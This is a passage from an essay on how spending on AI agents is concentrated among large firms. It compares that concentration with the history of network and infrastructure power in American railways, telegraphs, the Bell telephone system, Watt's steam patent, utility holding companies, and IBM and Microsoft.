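The gap could also narrow as other kinds of work catch up. Customer service rose from 0.8% of classified spending in June to 13.3% in October, and companies in every industry have customers to serve. But Kharazian finds that growth outside the leading sectors is still slow. In October, median spending per employee rose by 9% among the top 1% of firms and by about 6% at the median firm, so the gap widened slightly.

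Such uneven spending gives the biggest customers some power over their providers. A provider that earns most of its revenue from a few companies has good reason to offer them discounts, early access or better service, which smaller firms may not get. The similarity of these big customers weakens providers further, since a slump in technology funding would hit many of them at once.

To find out whether agents make firms larger, researchers would have to follow the same companies for years. Imas and colleagues propose recording each firm's payroll alongside its spending on AI, and counting rented agents as part of its size. They also want benchmarks that measure how much output rises as a team adds identical agents, because a small improvement in coordination could reorganize an industry without noticeably raising any model's score on individual tasks.

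## Railways, telegraphs and telephones: when network owners gained power

Small firms depended on networks they didn't own long before AI agents existed. American farmers and oil refiners needed railways in the 1870s, newspapers needed the telegraph, and by 1910 many businesses needed a telephone. In each industry a few companies came to own most of the network, and governments tried to limit what they could do with it. One limit was common carriage, a legal duty to serve everyone on fair and equal terms, which English courts had long imposed on ferrymen and innkeepers. Another was a duty of interconnection, which required a company to link its network to others so that their customers could reach each other. This was a separate duty because a company can treat all its own customers equally and still refuse to connect a rival.

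### Railways

Private companies built and owned almost all American railways, often with the help of public land and money. Track cost about the same to build whether it carried ten trains a day or one, so two lines that served the same cities tended to cut their rates until neither could pay the interest on its bonds. Investors kept building, and the network grew from about 93,000 miles in 1880 to more than 160,000 in 1890. Railways tried to end the price wars with pools, agreements to divide the traffic on a route. Courts wouldn't enforce them, and members often cheated.

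The financial panic of 1893 bankrupted companies that owned about a quarter of US railway track. Bankers, above all J. P. Morgan, reorganized many of them, cut their debts and brought former competitors under common control. By 1906 seven groups of investors controlled roughly two-thirds of the mileage.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Northern Securities Co. v. United States* (1904) includes the government's account of how this happened on one route. The Great Northern and the Northern Pacific each ran more than 5,500 miles of line and were the only railways crossing the northern states from the Great Lakes to the Pacific. The Northern Pacific became insolvent in 1893. Its bondholders planned to give half the stock of a successor company to the Great Northern's shareholders, but the Supreme Court stopped them in 1896. In 1901 the two railways jointly bought a third, the Burlington, which had another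 8,000 miles. Later that year the groups that controlled the first two, led by James J. Hill and by Morgan, put their shares into a new holding company, Northern Securities.

A railway could decide which of its customers prospered. The usual method was a rebate, a secret refund of part of the published rate. Suppose the published rate is $1 a barrel, and a large oil refiner gets 30 cents of it back while its smaller rival pays the full dollar. Under a harsher arrangement, called a drawback, the railway also gives the large refiner 30 cents of each dollar the rival pays.

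In 1872 John D. Rockefeller of Standard Oil and several other refiners agreed on a scheme of this kind with three railways. Oil producers' protests ended the scheme before it took effect, but while it still threatened rivals, Standard bought most of the competing refineries in Cleveland, and it went on collecting rebates afterwards. Rebates were partly justified because a refiner that fills whole trains on a schedule is cheaper to serve, but that can't explain a drawback, which was paid on competitors' shipments.

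Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, write that Standard later controlled oil transportation itself and used it to exclude competitors. They estimate that after the government broke up Standard in 1911, patenting in oil-related technologies rose by 14.9% relative to other technologies. So Standard's control may have prevented some inventions as well as closing refineries.

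Railways also sought political influence by giving free passes to legislators, judges and newspaper editors. In the late 1860s a congressman with a stake in the Union Pacific sold colleagues cheap shares in Crédit Mobilier, the company profiting from the line's construction. Several Midwestern states still set maximum rates in the 1870s under pressure from farmers, and the Supreme Court upheld their right to do so. In 1886 the Court reversed course and barred states from setting rates for interstate traffic, which left most long-distance freight unregulated until Congress acted.

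The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required "reasonable and just" rates, banned rebates and pools, and made railways publish their prices. It also created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to enforce these rules. The ICC had to ask courts to enforce its orders, and in 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that it had no power to set future rates. By 1905, railways had won 15 of the 16 cases about ICC rate orders that reached the Supreme Court. The ban on pools may have sped up consolidation, because companies that couldn't legally agree on prices could still merge. The Hepburn Act of 1906 let the ICC set maximum rates and made its orders take effect unless a court suspended them.

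The Northern Securities case limited ownership directly. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the holding company illegally restrained trade, and barred it from voting its railway shares or collecting dividends on them. The practical effect was modest because Northern Securities handed the shares back to its investors in proportion to their stakes, so the same people ended up owning parts of both railways. Hill and Morgan kept much of their influence over two companies that were now legally separate.

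In the 1960s the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that federal regulation had served the railways' interests. In his view, they were losing money to price wars and rebates that they couldn't end themselves, and they preferred a single federal regulator to dozens of state ones. Their support for the Elkins Act of 1903, which strengthened the ban on rebates, is consistent with his argument. The evidence against it is that they resisted the rate powers in the Hepburn Act, and that the Interstate Commerce Commission refused their request for general rate increases in 1911. The historian Albro Martin blamed such refusals for depriving the railways of investment. The commission seems to have helped the railways when shippers wanted the same thing, as many did when it came to ending rebates, but to have opposed them on rates, at least until the First World War.

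### Telegraphs

The American government could have owned the telegraph from the start. According to Nonnenmacher's *History of the U.S. Telegraph Industry*, Samuel Morse tried to sell the government his patent, but Congress paid only for an experimental line between Baltimore and Washington. Morse's business manager then sold rights piece by piece to regional investors, and inventors with rival patents built their own lines. By 1851 there were 75 telegraph companies. Four of them competed between New York and Buffalo, where rates fell by more than half as new firms entered.

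By 1866 Western Union had absorbed its last two large competitors, leaving one large telegraph company. Efficiency was part of the reason. A message from Boston to St. Louis might pass through five firms, and if it arrived garbled or not at all, each could blame the others. A single owner was responsible for the whole route and could put all its wires on one set of poles. Law and collusion also contributed. In 1852 the Supreme Court held that one of the rival systems infringed Morse's patent, and its lines merged with Morse lines. Six regional companies also formed a pool. Nonnenmacher attributes the mergers to both efficiency and market power. The two would be hard to separate, because a newcomer now had to build a national network before it could offer the same service.

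Western Union had over 90% of the telegraph market, but its average price fell from $1.09 a message in 1867 to 30 cents in 1900, while its traffic grew from 5.8 million messages a year to 63.2 million. Prices in general fell much more slowly. Customers therefore gained a great deal under a monopoly, though perhaps less than they would have with competition. Western Union kept 30 to 40 cents of each dollar of revenue as net profit, or roughly 9 to 12 cents on an average message in 1900.

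Rivals with enough money could enter the telegraph market, and two did without ending Western Union's dominance. The financier Jay Gould built up one from 1874 and used it to gain control of Western Union itself in 1881. The other, the Postal Telegraph Company, was headed by a mining millionaire. It bought bankrupt lines in the 1880s and held between 10% and 20% of the market at various times.

Western Union's power over information worried people more than its prices did. From 1867 to 1881 it had a symbiotic relationship with the Associated Press (AP), which supplied news by wire to papers across the country, according to Cameron Blevins's notes on Menahem Blondheim's book *News over the Wires*. Newspapers outside the AP had trouble getting national news, and AP papers had reason not to offend Western Union.

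The presidential election of 1876, whose result was disputed for months, showed what such an alliance could do. Lasar (2011) describes how Western Union secretly gave the AP's general agent telegrams that leading Democrats had sent each other. The agent relayed what he learned to the camp of the Republican candidate, Rutherford B. Hayes, with advice on what to do next. Western Union meanwhile insisted that it kept all messages "strictly private and confidential". The History News Network adds that the company leaked a telegram to the pro-Hayes *New York Times*. Hayes won after a special commission decided the disputed votes, and nobody can say whether the intercepted messages changed the outcome. But a private company could read one party's plans and hand them to the other, a power that its prices and market share would not have revealed.

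Congress began debating the telegraph monopoly as soon as it existed. The Telegraph Act of 1866 offered telegraph companies routes along post roads, and in return gave the government an option to buy their lines after five years. The government never used that option. In *The Telegraph Act of 1866*, Wolff defends the debate behind the law as a bold response to a monopoly larger than any the country had seen, but acknowledges that the law's aims were limited. In almost every session, members of Congress introduced bills to regulate the industry or bring the government into it, and Western Union's lobbyists blocked nearly all of them.

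Britain nationalized its telegraphs, a step the United States only debated. An act of 1868 let the Post Office buy the private telegraph companies, and another in 1869 gave it a monopoly. From 1870 anyone could send twenty words to any part of the country for a shilling. Provincial newspapers, which had complained about the news that the telegraph companies supplied, set up their own agency, the Press Association, and sent its reports over the public wires at low rates, so the owner of the wires no longer chose the news. But the government paid much more for the companies than it had expected, and the service struggled to cover the interest. Public ownership also meant that the state could read its citizens' telegrams, restrained only by law and habit.

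In the United States, the telephone eventually curbed Western Union's telegraph monopoly, which Congress hadn't done. Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876 and offered the patent to Western Union for $100,000. The company refused, tried to compete, and left the telephone business in 1879 under a contract that divided the telephone and telegraph markets. Hochfelder points out that the contract didn't keep Bell's successors out of long-distance communication. In 1909 AT&T, the telephone company that grew out of Bell's patents, bought 30% of Western Union's stock and took control of the company. The monopoly was by then 43 years old, so customers had waited a long time for a substitute.

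### Telephones

Bell's two basic patents gave it a legal monopoly on telephones until they expired in 1893 and 1894. About 6,000 independent companies then started up, most of them in towns where Bell had no service, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*. Purple Motes' *early U.S. telephone competition* reports 266,000 American telephones at the start of 1894, 89% of them in the Bell System, AT&T's group of companies. By the start of 1908 there were 6.1 million, and Bell had half.

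Bell had lost 39 percentage points of market share, but its telephones had increased from about 237,000 to about 3 million. Its inflation-adjusted revenue per telephone fell by about half, probably mainly because it cut prices. AT&T told its shareholders in 1909 that competition had nothing to do with the decline, noting that revenue per telephone had fallen just as much in cities without a rival. But AT&T compared only cities that already had telephones in 1894, which left out the competition to wire places that had none, a large part of the total.

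AT&T competed with independent telephone companies mainly by refusing to connect them to its Bell system. In a hypothetical town with 700 telephones on Bell's system and 300 on an independent's, a Bell subscriber can call 699 others without a link, and an independent's subscriber only 299. With a link, everyone can call 999. The independent's customers gain more than twice as many people to call as Bell's do, and Bell loses its strongest selling point. Because the systems were not connected, many businesses paid for two telephones. Bell's long-distance lines increased its advantage, because the independents had no comparable network.

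Cybertelecom (2017) adds that AT&T used its ties to J. P. Morgan to restrict the independents' access to capital, and refused to sell them the superior equipment that its subsidiary Western Electric made. Many independents closed or sold their businesses to AT&T.

Theodore Vail, who became AT&T's president in 1907, argued publicly for monopoly. Two telephone systems in one town duplicated wires and switchboards, yet customers of one couldn't call customers of the other, so Vail wanted a single regulated network that connected everyone. Divided service was a real problem, but a duty to interconnect would also have solved it, without putting every exchange under one owner.

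After the government threatened an antitrust case, AT&T's vice president Nathan Kingsbury wrote to the attorney general in December 1913 with three promises, known as the Kingsbury Commitment. AT&T would sell its stake in Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies if the Interstate Commerce Commission objected, and let independent telephone companies connect to its long-distance lines.

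The third promise was much weaker than it sounded. Broadband Breakfast reports that the promise covered only exchanges more than fifty miles apart, and that each call cost an extra ten cents and had to travel entirely over Bell's wires. An independent's subscribers could call Bell subscribers this way, but Bell subscribers couldn't call them. Independents could offer their customers long-distance calls but couldn't build a rival long-distance business, and the promise did nothing to help local competition.

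The limit on acquisitions weakened too. From 1917 Bell could buy an independent system if it sold the same number of telephones to independents elsewhere. These swaps kept the national totals balanced but left one company in each town. In 1921 Congress let the ICC approve mergers, and by 1934 the commission had approved 271 of 274. Bell's share of telephones rose from 64% in 1921 to 83% in 1939, when it also had 98% of the long-distance wire.

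By then AT&T was a regulated monopoly. State commissions oversaw local rates, and from 1934 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) oversaw calls between states. As a common carrier, AT&T had to serve the public at approved rates. These rules gave customers some protection, but gave very little to companies that wanted to compete with AT&T in selling equipment or services.

### Opening Bell's patents

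The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1949 for monopolizing telephone equipment. Bell's operating companies bought all their equipment from Western Electric, which had more than 90% of the market. The government wanted AT&T to give up Western Electric, which would then split into three competing companies.

AT&T used its military importance to avoid losing Western Electric. Bell Laboratories, its research arm, had worked on radar during the Second World War and later helped develop nuclear weapons. Harold Greene, the judge who later presided over AT&T's breakup, recounted the episode in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (1983). According to AT&T's lawyer, Attorney General Herbert Brownell said in 1953 that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case". The defense secretary then sent Brownell a letter, written by AT&T, warning that the loss of Western Electric would harm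 vital national interests. AT&T had this political power because the government needed something that it couldn't easily get elsewhere.

The settlement of January 1956, a consent decree, left AT&T intact but barred it from every business except telecommunications. AT&T also had to license its existing patents for free and later ones for a reasonable fee. The existing patents numbered 7,820, or 1.3% of all American patents then in force, and included those on the transistor.

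*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) measured how much other inventors built on Bell's patents by counting citations, since a new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on. It compared Bell's patents with others from the same year and technology class that had received equally many citations before the lawsuit. An earlier version of the study (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) matched 4,533 Bell patents to about 70,000 others and found that the two groups received citations at nearly the same rate until 1954. Bell's patents received more from 1955, after AT&T had proposed licensing as a way to settle.

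From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited every 100 Bell patents about 13.5 times a year. Without the decree, they would have cited them an estimated 11.5 times, so the decree raised citations by about 17%. Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for most of the increase. Their citations rose by 32%, compared with 6% for everyone else.

The main worry about such a comparison is that Bell's technologies might have been about to become more widely used anyway. Watzinger and colleagues checked this with General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT, which already had patent-sharing agreements with Bell and so gained nothing from the decree. These companies didn't cite Bell's patents more often after it. Bell cited its own patents slightly less, but that drop was smaller than the rise in citations by others. In the first five years, patenting grew by about 25% more in fields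 that contained a newly opened Bell patent than in similar fields that didn't. This result is less secure because the gap had started to widen in 1953, before anybody outside the negotiations could have known the terms.

The gain in citations came almost entirely from industries outside telecommunications. Bell only supplied technology to those industries, so anyone who used its patents there could sell the result. In telephone equipment, an inventor could now copy Bell's designs but still had almost nobody to sell to, because Bell's operating companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other makers' telephones. One witness told Congress it was "rather a useless thing" to have the right to make a product with no market.

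The decree therefore did a lot of good, though mostly by accident. It spread technology to industries outside the lawsuit, but left in place the monopoly that the lawsuit had challenged.

### From Carterfone to the breakup

Competition in telephone equipment began with the Carterfone, which connected two-way radios to the telephone network. AT&T's rules forbade customers to attach outside devices. In 1968 the FCC struck down those rules and allowed devices that did not harm the network. AT&T then required customers to use its own protective connector with competitors' equipment, which made that equipment more expensive to use. A similar struggle followed over long-distance calls, because MCI, a new company, needed access to Bell's local networks to reach its customers. Greene counted ten years from the Carterfone decision until a court put the principle of competition beyond dispute.

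The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974. AT&T's Bell System then had about a million employees and more than 80% of each of the markets for local service, long-distance service and telephone equipment. Local service mattered most, because every long-distance company and equipment maker needed access to the local networks.

AT&T and the government agreed on a breakup in 1982, and Greene had to decide whether it served the public. He considered keeping AT&T whole and restricting its conduct, but found that for thirty years, whenever regulators or courts blocked one anticompetitive practice, the company had moved to another. Two former heads of the FCC office responsible for AT&T testified that the commission had never been able to enforce the law against it. A court would have needed a permanent staff to do better. Greene also rejected a plan to separate only Western Electric and Bell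 Laboratories, because AT&T would still have controlled nearly all calls and Bell Laboratories' research might have suffered.

Many people wrote to oppose the breakup, arguing that AT&T provided excellent, affordable service, including in remote areas, and that small investors relied on its shares. Greene took the argument about service seriously, but concluded that regulators could keep local rates down by charging long-distance companies for access to local networks.

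On January 1, 1984, AT&T's 22 local companies became seven independent regional ones. They had to give every long-distance company the same access as AT&T and couldn't make equipment. Watzinger and Schnitzer report that Western Electric's share of the local companies' equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. The number of American companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987.

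Patenting also rose. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared technologies in which Bell had been active with similar ones in which it hadn't, and found an increase of 19% (plausibly between 7% and 31%), or about 1,065 patents a year. Bell's own patenting fell by about a quarter, or 107 patents a year, but its number of important inventions held up. Companies can patent more without inventing more, but research spending in the industry also jumped, which is some evidence that invention increased too. Rules and technology were both changing in the 1980s. Watzinger and Schnitzer tested for some of these changes, but evidence from a single breakup can't rule out that others contributed to the increase.

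After the breakup, each regional company still had a near-monopoly on local service in its territory and still needed a regulator to control its prices. But it no longer had a long-distance business or a factory to favor.

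## Steam engines, electricity and computers: when ownership spread

Customers could own the steam engines, electric motors and computers that did their work, and in time a great many did, whereas a farmer who shipped wheat by rail in 1880 could not have bought a railway. But people who owned their machines still depended on others. A Cornish mine with its own steam engine had to pay for the right to run it, a workshop with an electric motor needed current from someone else's power station, and a personal computer was nearly useless without an operating system.

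### Steam engines in the Cornish mines

Thomas Newcomen built a practical steam pump for draining mines in 1712. It spread through the coalfields, where fuel was cheap, but it burned too much coal for most of the copper and tin mines of Cornwall, which had to ship their coal in from Wales. In 1769 James Watt patented a separate condenser, which cooled the steam without cooling the cylinder and so saved a lot of coal. Parliament extended the patent to 1800.

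Watt and his business partner, Matthew Boulton, put up 49 pumping engines in Cornwall between 1777 and 1801 (Nuvolari, 2001, *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*). They supplied drawings, supervision and a few important parts at cost. Each mine bought everything else and built the engine house, so it owned the engine. Boulton and Watt profited from an annual royalty of one-third of what the mine saved on coal compared with a Newcomen engine doing the same work.

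Engineers measured an engine's efficiency by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot on a bushel of coal. The better Newcomen engines reached 7 to 10 million, and Watt's first ones 18 million. If a Newcomen engine with a duty of 9 million burned 90 tons of coal a month, Watt's engine would burn 45 tons for the same work. The mine would pay Boulton and Watt the price of 15 of the 45 tons it saved and keep the rest of the savings.

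Mines accepted these terms gladly at first but came to hate them. Royalties were highest in winter, when there was most water to pump and the mines produced least ore, and mines learned what they owed only afterwards. Boulton and Watt also refused to license the patent to Cornish engineers who wanted to improve the engine, including Jonathan Hornblower, who had developed an engine that used the same steam in two cylinders in turn. Some mines hired local engineers to build "pirate" engines, and Boulton and Watt won a complete victory in the resulting lawsuits in 1799. The patent expired a year later, and the Cornish mines never ordered another engine from them.

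Nuvolari finds that engines did not improve immediately after the patent ended. The mines kept the savings and neglected their engines until 1811, when a group of mine managers started *Lean's Engine Reporter*, a monthly journal that published the design, operating methods and performance of each engine. At about the same time, Richard Trevithick built a pumping engine that used high-pressure steam, and let anyone copy it. An engineer writing in 1844 reported that average duty had risen since 1821 from 28 million to more than 50 million, and the duty of the best engines from 47 million to over 100 million. The best engines therefore needed about a quarter as much coal for the same work as Watt's mature design, which had reached 26 million.

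The mines had unusual reasons to share what they knew. Their investors often held shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the district. Engineers moved from job to job, and good published figures for their engines helped them find the next one. No theory could yet predict how well a design would work, so comparing existing engines was the best guide. Cornish engineers took out only 14 of the 873 British steam-engine patents granted between 1750 and 1852, and eight of those came before the *Reporter* started.

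It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from sharing, because the journal and the high-pressure engine appeared at almost the same time. Money also affected efficiency, which rose fastest while Cornish copper mining was expanding. Average duty slowly declined when the industry shrank after the 1850s.

Economists also disagree about how much harm Watt's patent did. Michele Boldrin and David Levine, quoted in Reason's *Steam Engine Time Delay*, argue that few engines were built under the patent and that competitors held back their inventions until it expired. Selgin and Turner's *James Watt as Intellectual Monopolist* (2006) rejects Boldrin and Levine's claim that the patent delayed the Industrial Revolution by as much as two decades. Selgin and Turner's later paper, *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded* (2011), attributes the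 late arrival of high-pressure steam partly to a widespread belief that it was too dangerous. It adds that the patent may even have helped by pushing Trevithick to look for a way around it.

Part of the argument is about how much Watt's patent legally covered. *Intellectual Steam* (2010), a summary of the debate, explains that Boldrin and Levine think the patent was broad enough to block rival technologies, while Selgin and Turner reply that English law didn't allow anyone to patent a general idea. Nuvolari also reads the patent broadly and thinks it did serious damage. Bottomley (2021), in *Did James Watt's Patent(s) Really Delay the Industrial Revolution?*, uses archives to argue that Boulton and Watt disliked going to court and were eventually willing to license.

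The dates partly support both sides. Trevithick and a partner patented a steam engine in 1802, two years after Watt's patent expired, as one would expect if inventors had been waiting. But if Watt's patent had been the main obstacle to better pumping engines, the mines are unlikely to have let their engines deteriorate for a decade after it expired. The patent probably slowed some improvements in Cornwall, but it is much less plausible that it delayed the whole Industrial Revolution by decades.

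The patent's expiry and the sharing of designs did not change who owned the ore. Investors usually leased a mine for 21 years and paid the landowner a share of the ore, from an eighteenth in deep, expensive mines to a tenth in the most profitable ones. Better engines made deposits more valuable, so landowners gained from the engines without owning or improving any.

### Electric motors and the power stations behind them

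Around 1900, steam engines still supplied about 80% of the power that drove machines in American factories (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). One large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Small engines wasted much more fuel than large ones, so many small manufacturers rented floor space in a big building and connected their own machines to a shaft driven by the landlord's engine.

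With electric motors, workshops no longer depended on a landlord for power. A workshop could buy a motor of a few horsepower, put it anywhere and pay only for the current it used. By 1929, electric motors supplied about 78% of the power that drove factory machinery.

Factories gained more from the flexibility of electric motors than from cheaper power, since driving the machines probably made up about a twentieth of their costs. With a motor on each machine, a factory could arrange its machines in the order of the work and run one without turning every shaft in the building. An engineering professor who collected manufacturers' reports in 1901 found that output often rose by 20% to 30% with the same workers, machines and floor space. The reports came from enthusiasts, but American manufacturing productivity did grow much faster once such motors became common in the 1920s. Factories kept much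 of this gain because electricity was cheap, but a factory that spent 2% of its budget on electricity would still lose all its production if the current stopped.

At first most factories with motors generated their own electricity. According to Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing*, bought electricity drove 36% of factory motor capacity in 1909, 57% in 1919, 64% in 1929 and 79% in 1954. Steam turbines had made large power stations much cheaper per unit of output, and utilities merged small systems to find enough customers for these stations. They also recruited customers. In 1905, for example, Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and installed them for free.

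Factories kept their own power stations, however. Between 1909 and 1929, the capacity of motors running on self-generated power quadrupled, while the capacity of those running on bought power grew thirteenfold. Unlike a small workshop, a large factory could plausibly threaten to generate its own electricity if a utility charged too much.

### Samuel Insull and the holding companies

Samuel Insull did more than anyone to build the American utility industry. He came from England as Thomas Edison's secretary and in 1892 took over Chicago Edison, then one of thirty companies with power stations in the city. *From Insull to Enron* (Cudahy and Henderson, 2005) describes his strategy as a cycle in which bigger power stations lowered costs, lower prices brought in customers, and more customers justified still bigger stations.

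City governments threatened this plan. The number of city-owned electric systems more than tripled between 1896 and 1906. Insull proposed that utilities accept regulation by state commissions, which would protect customers from unreasonable rates and leave each company with a legal monopoly. Other utility managers came to support the idea, largely because it would keep cities from taking over their businesses. More than thirty states passed laws to regulate utilities this way within a few years of 1907.

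The commissions regulated the company that supplied a town's electricity but not whoever owned that company. From 1912 Insull bought utilities outside Chicago through Middle West Utilities, a holding company (one that exists to own shares in other companies). By the mid-1920s it operated in 32 states. Even critics accepted that holding companies had been useful early on, since they could borrow more cheaply than a small-town utility and provide it with experienced engineers. But they also let a few people control a huge amount of other people's property.

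Here is a simplified example with invented figures, in millions of dollars. Each company raises three-quarters of its money from bonds, which carry no vote, and a quarter from voting shares. Whoever holds half the voting shares (strictly, one share more than half) controls the company.

| Company | Assets | Bonds | Voting shares | Cost of half the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local utilities | 512 | 384 | 128 | 64 |
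| Holding company | 64 | 48 | 16 | 8 |
| Top holding company | 8 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

The holding company spends its $64 million on half the votes in the utilities. The top holding company spends its $8 million on half the votes in the holding company. An investor with $1 million can then control the top company, and through it $512 million worth of power stations and lines. Each layer divides the money needed by eight, so a fourth layer would reduce it to $125,000.

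Pyramids of this kind are very profitable in good years but collapse easily in bad ones. Suppose the utilities earn 6% on their assets, or $30.7 million, and all the bonds pay 5%. After each layer has paid its interest and passed on the rest, the investor's $1 million earns $690,000 a year. If the utilities' earnings fall by a third, they can still pay their own bondholders and keep supplying electricity. But the holding company receives only $640,000, owes $2.4 million in interest, and goes bankrupt.

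According to *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies* (1995), a staff report of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), pyramids of holding companies let the holders of common stock worth less than 1% of total assets control five utility systems in 1931. Around that time, three systems generated 44.5% of the electricity from private utilities.

Insull also sold securities to the public on a scale few companies had tried. The number of people in Illinois who held utility securities rose from 50,000 in 1919 to nearly 500,000 in 1921. Insull hoped that customers who owned a stake would stop voting for politicians who attacked utilities. Most of the shares they bought had no vote. Cudahy and Henderson point out that selling to the public strengthened Insull's control, because many small investors could not give him orders as a few large financiers might have.

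### Collapse, inquiry and the 1935 Act

In 1930 Insull's companies borrowed heavily to buy out a financier who had been accumulating their shares, and they pledged shares of their own as security. Share prices kept falling, the lenders demanded more security, and by the spring of 1932 the companies had none left to give. Their failure wiped out the holdings of 600,000 shareholders and 500,000 bondholders. Prosecutors charged Insull with fraud and other crimes, but he was acquitted every time. Much of what ruined his investors may therefore have been legal.

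Many other companies failed besides his. Purcell (1946), in *Statement of Ganson Purcell*, told Congress that 53 utility holding companies went into receivership or bankruptcy proceedings between September 1929 and April 1936. The public held more than $1.6 billion of their securities. Only 36 of the utilities that supplied customers failed, with $345 million of securities. The Depression hurt both, but the holding companies had heavier losses, as one would expect from the arithmetic of a pyramid.

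The Federal Trade Commission had begun investigating in 1928, before the crash, and its report eventually filled 101 volumes. The commission found that holding companies charged their own utilities for engineering and management at profits of 50% to over 300% of cost in some cases. They also overstated the value of what they owned. Because regulators usually let a utility earn a return based on the value of its plant, inflating that value could raise customers' bills.

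Purcell, then chairman of the SEC, gave Congress an example from 1927. Electric Bond and Share, a holding company that controlled 14% of the country's electricity, was reorganizing its utilities in Pennsylvania. One of its lawyers wrote a memorandum advising it to combine several transactions so that the state commission would find the original costs "much more difficult to unravel". The plan's author wrote in the margin, "Is not scrambling just a matter of presentation?" The new utility added about $85 million to the stated value of its plant for assets that had originally cost $37 million. If the commission had allowed a 7% return on the extra $48 million, customers would have paid $3.4 million more a year. Purcell was arguing against weakening the law his agency enforced, so he had reason to choose a striking case, but the memorandum came from the company's own files.

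Congress responded with the Public Utility Holding Company Act, the first part of the *Public Utility Act of 1935*. It listed control "through disproportionately small investment" as an abuse. It generally limited each holding company to one connected system in one region and made it remove unnecessary layers of companies. Companies that provided services to utilities in the same group had to do so at cost. Any company with 10% of a utility's voting shares counted as a holding company unless the SEC decided otherwise, because 10% could be enough for control when the other shares were spread among many shareholders.

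The industry challenged the law in court, and the SEC only began breaking up the big systems in 1940. By June 1945 holding companies had given up 342 subsidiaries with $4.3 billion in assets, often by selling the shares to the public or distributing them to their own shareholders. The reorganization was mostly complete by 1952.

The Act dispersed control of the industry but did not make suppliers compete for customers. A household still had one electricity supplier, but its state commission could now regulate that supplier without a distant owner hiding the accounts. By 1995 the SEC's staff thought the Act had largely achieved its purpose and was hindering useful mergers and investment. They recommended repealing it if regulators kept access to the companies' books, and Congress repealed it in 2005.

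### City utilities and farm cooperatives

Some Americans got their electricity from suppliers they owned. Many cities kept their systems through the holding-company era, and about 2,000 public utilities, most of them small, still serve roughly one American in seven. Customers of these utilities can vote out the officials responsible for them, a check on the owner that customers of Insull's companies lacked.

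Private power companies often wouldn't serve farmers at all. Suppose a mile of power line cost $1,500. In a city it might serve 100 homes, at $15 each, but in the country it might serve three farms, at $500 each. In 1935 only about 11% of American farms had electricity from a power line.

In 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration, which offered long-term, low-interest loans to anyone who would build power lines in the countryside. Private utilities showed little interest, so most of the money went to cooperatives that farmers set up. Members owned the cooperative together, and each had one vote however much electricity they used. The agency also developed simpler designs that made lines much cheaper to build. About a third of farms had electricity by 1941 and more than 90% by the early 1950s.

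The cooperatives were only part of the reason electricity spread to farms. Private utilities connected many farms too, sometimes rushing to build along the best roads before a cooperative could. Farm incomes also rose sharply in the 1940s, so more families could afford to wire their homes. But the private companies had been free to serve farmers for decades and had reached only one in nine, which suggests that cheap public loans and a new kind of owner made a large difference.

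Like the factories with motors, most cooperatives depended on someone else's power stations. They owned poles and wires but bought electricity wholesale from private utilities or federal dams. If the wholesale price was too high, members could vote for new directors but couldn't make the supplier charge less. Groups of cooperatives later built power stations together, partly to escape this dependence on suppliers.

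### From IBM to the personal computer

David writes in *Understanding the Digital Economy's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that computers began with a "specialized and limited role" in organizations. In the 1960s IBM supplied about 70% of the large computers that businesses used. It usually leased them at a single price that included software, training and support. Independent companies that wanted to sell programs to IBM's customers therefore had to compete with software that seemed free.

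In June 1969 IBM announced that it would charge separately for much of its software and services. The Justice Department had sued it for monopolization that January, in a case the government dropped in 1982. Historians disagree about whether the lawsuit influenced IBM's decision more than the rising cost of writing software, which the company could no longer easily hide in the price of a machine. Independent software companies could now compete on price, and the industry grew quickly in the 1970s. IBM continued to include its basic operating software with the machine for some years, so the change opened only part of the software market to competition.

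By then IBM had lost control of part of its business in another way. In 1981 it launched a personal computer built mainly from other companies' parts, including a processor from Intel and an operating system from Microsoft, then a small company. Microsoft kept the right to license its system to other manufacturers. Once competitors worked out how to copy the one important piece of software IBM owned, dozens of them sold machines that ran the same programs. Prices fell, and the share of American households with a computer rose from 8% in 1984 to 51% in 2000.

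Millions of people now owned a computer outright, and no company could switch it off remotely. But programmers wrote for the operating system with the most users, and users chose the system with the most programs, so a competitor had to attract both groups. Microsoft's share of operating systems for this type of computer stayed above 90% throughout the 1990s, while the companies that built the machines competed for thin profits.

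Microsoft's contracts strengthened its position. Some manufacturers paid it a fee for every computer they shipped, whatever software was on it. A manufacturer that sold 100 computers, ten of them with a competitor's system, still paid Microsoft for all 100, so whatever the competitor charged was an added expense. Microsoft agreed in a 1994 settlement to stop charging this way.

In 1998 the Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft over its treatment of Netscape, which made a popular web browser. Microsoft feared that programmers would start writing programs for the browser that could run on any operating system. It tied its own browser to Windows and pressed computer makers not to promote Netscape's. In 2000 a judge ordered the company split in two, with one part keeping Windows and the other everything else. The next year an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally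 protected its monopoly but threw out the breakup order. The eventual settlement required Microsoft to let computer makers promote rival software and to publish technical details that other companies needed to work with Windows.

Microsoft continued to dominate desktop computers for many years after the settlement. But Windows mattered less because people increasingly used websites and then phones, which didn't need it. The case may also have helped, as some of Microsoft's critics believe, by making the company more cautious about crushing young internet companies. This is hard to show because nobody can observe what Microsoft would have done without the lawsuit.

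### Renting computers again

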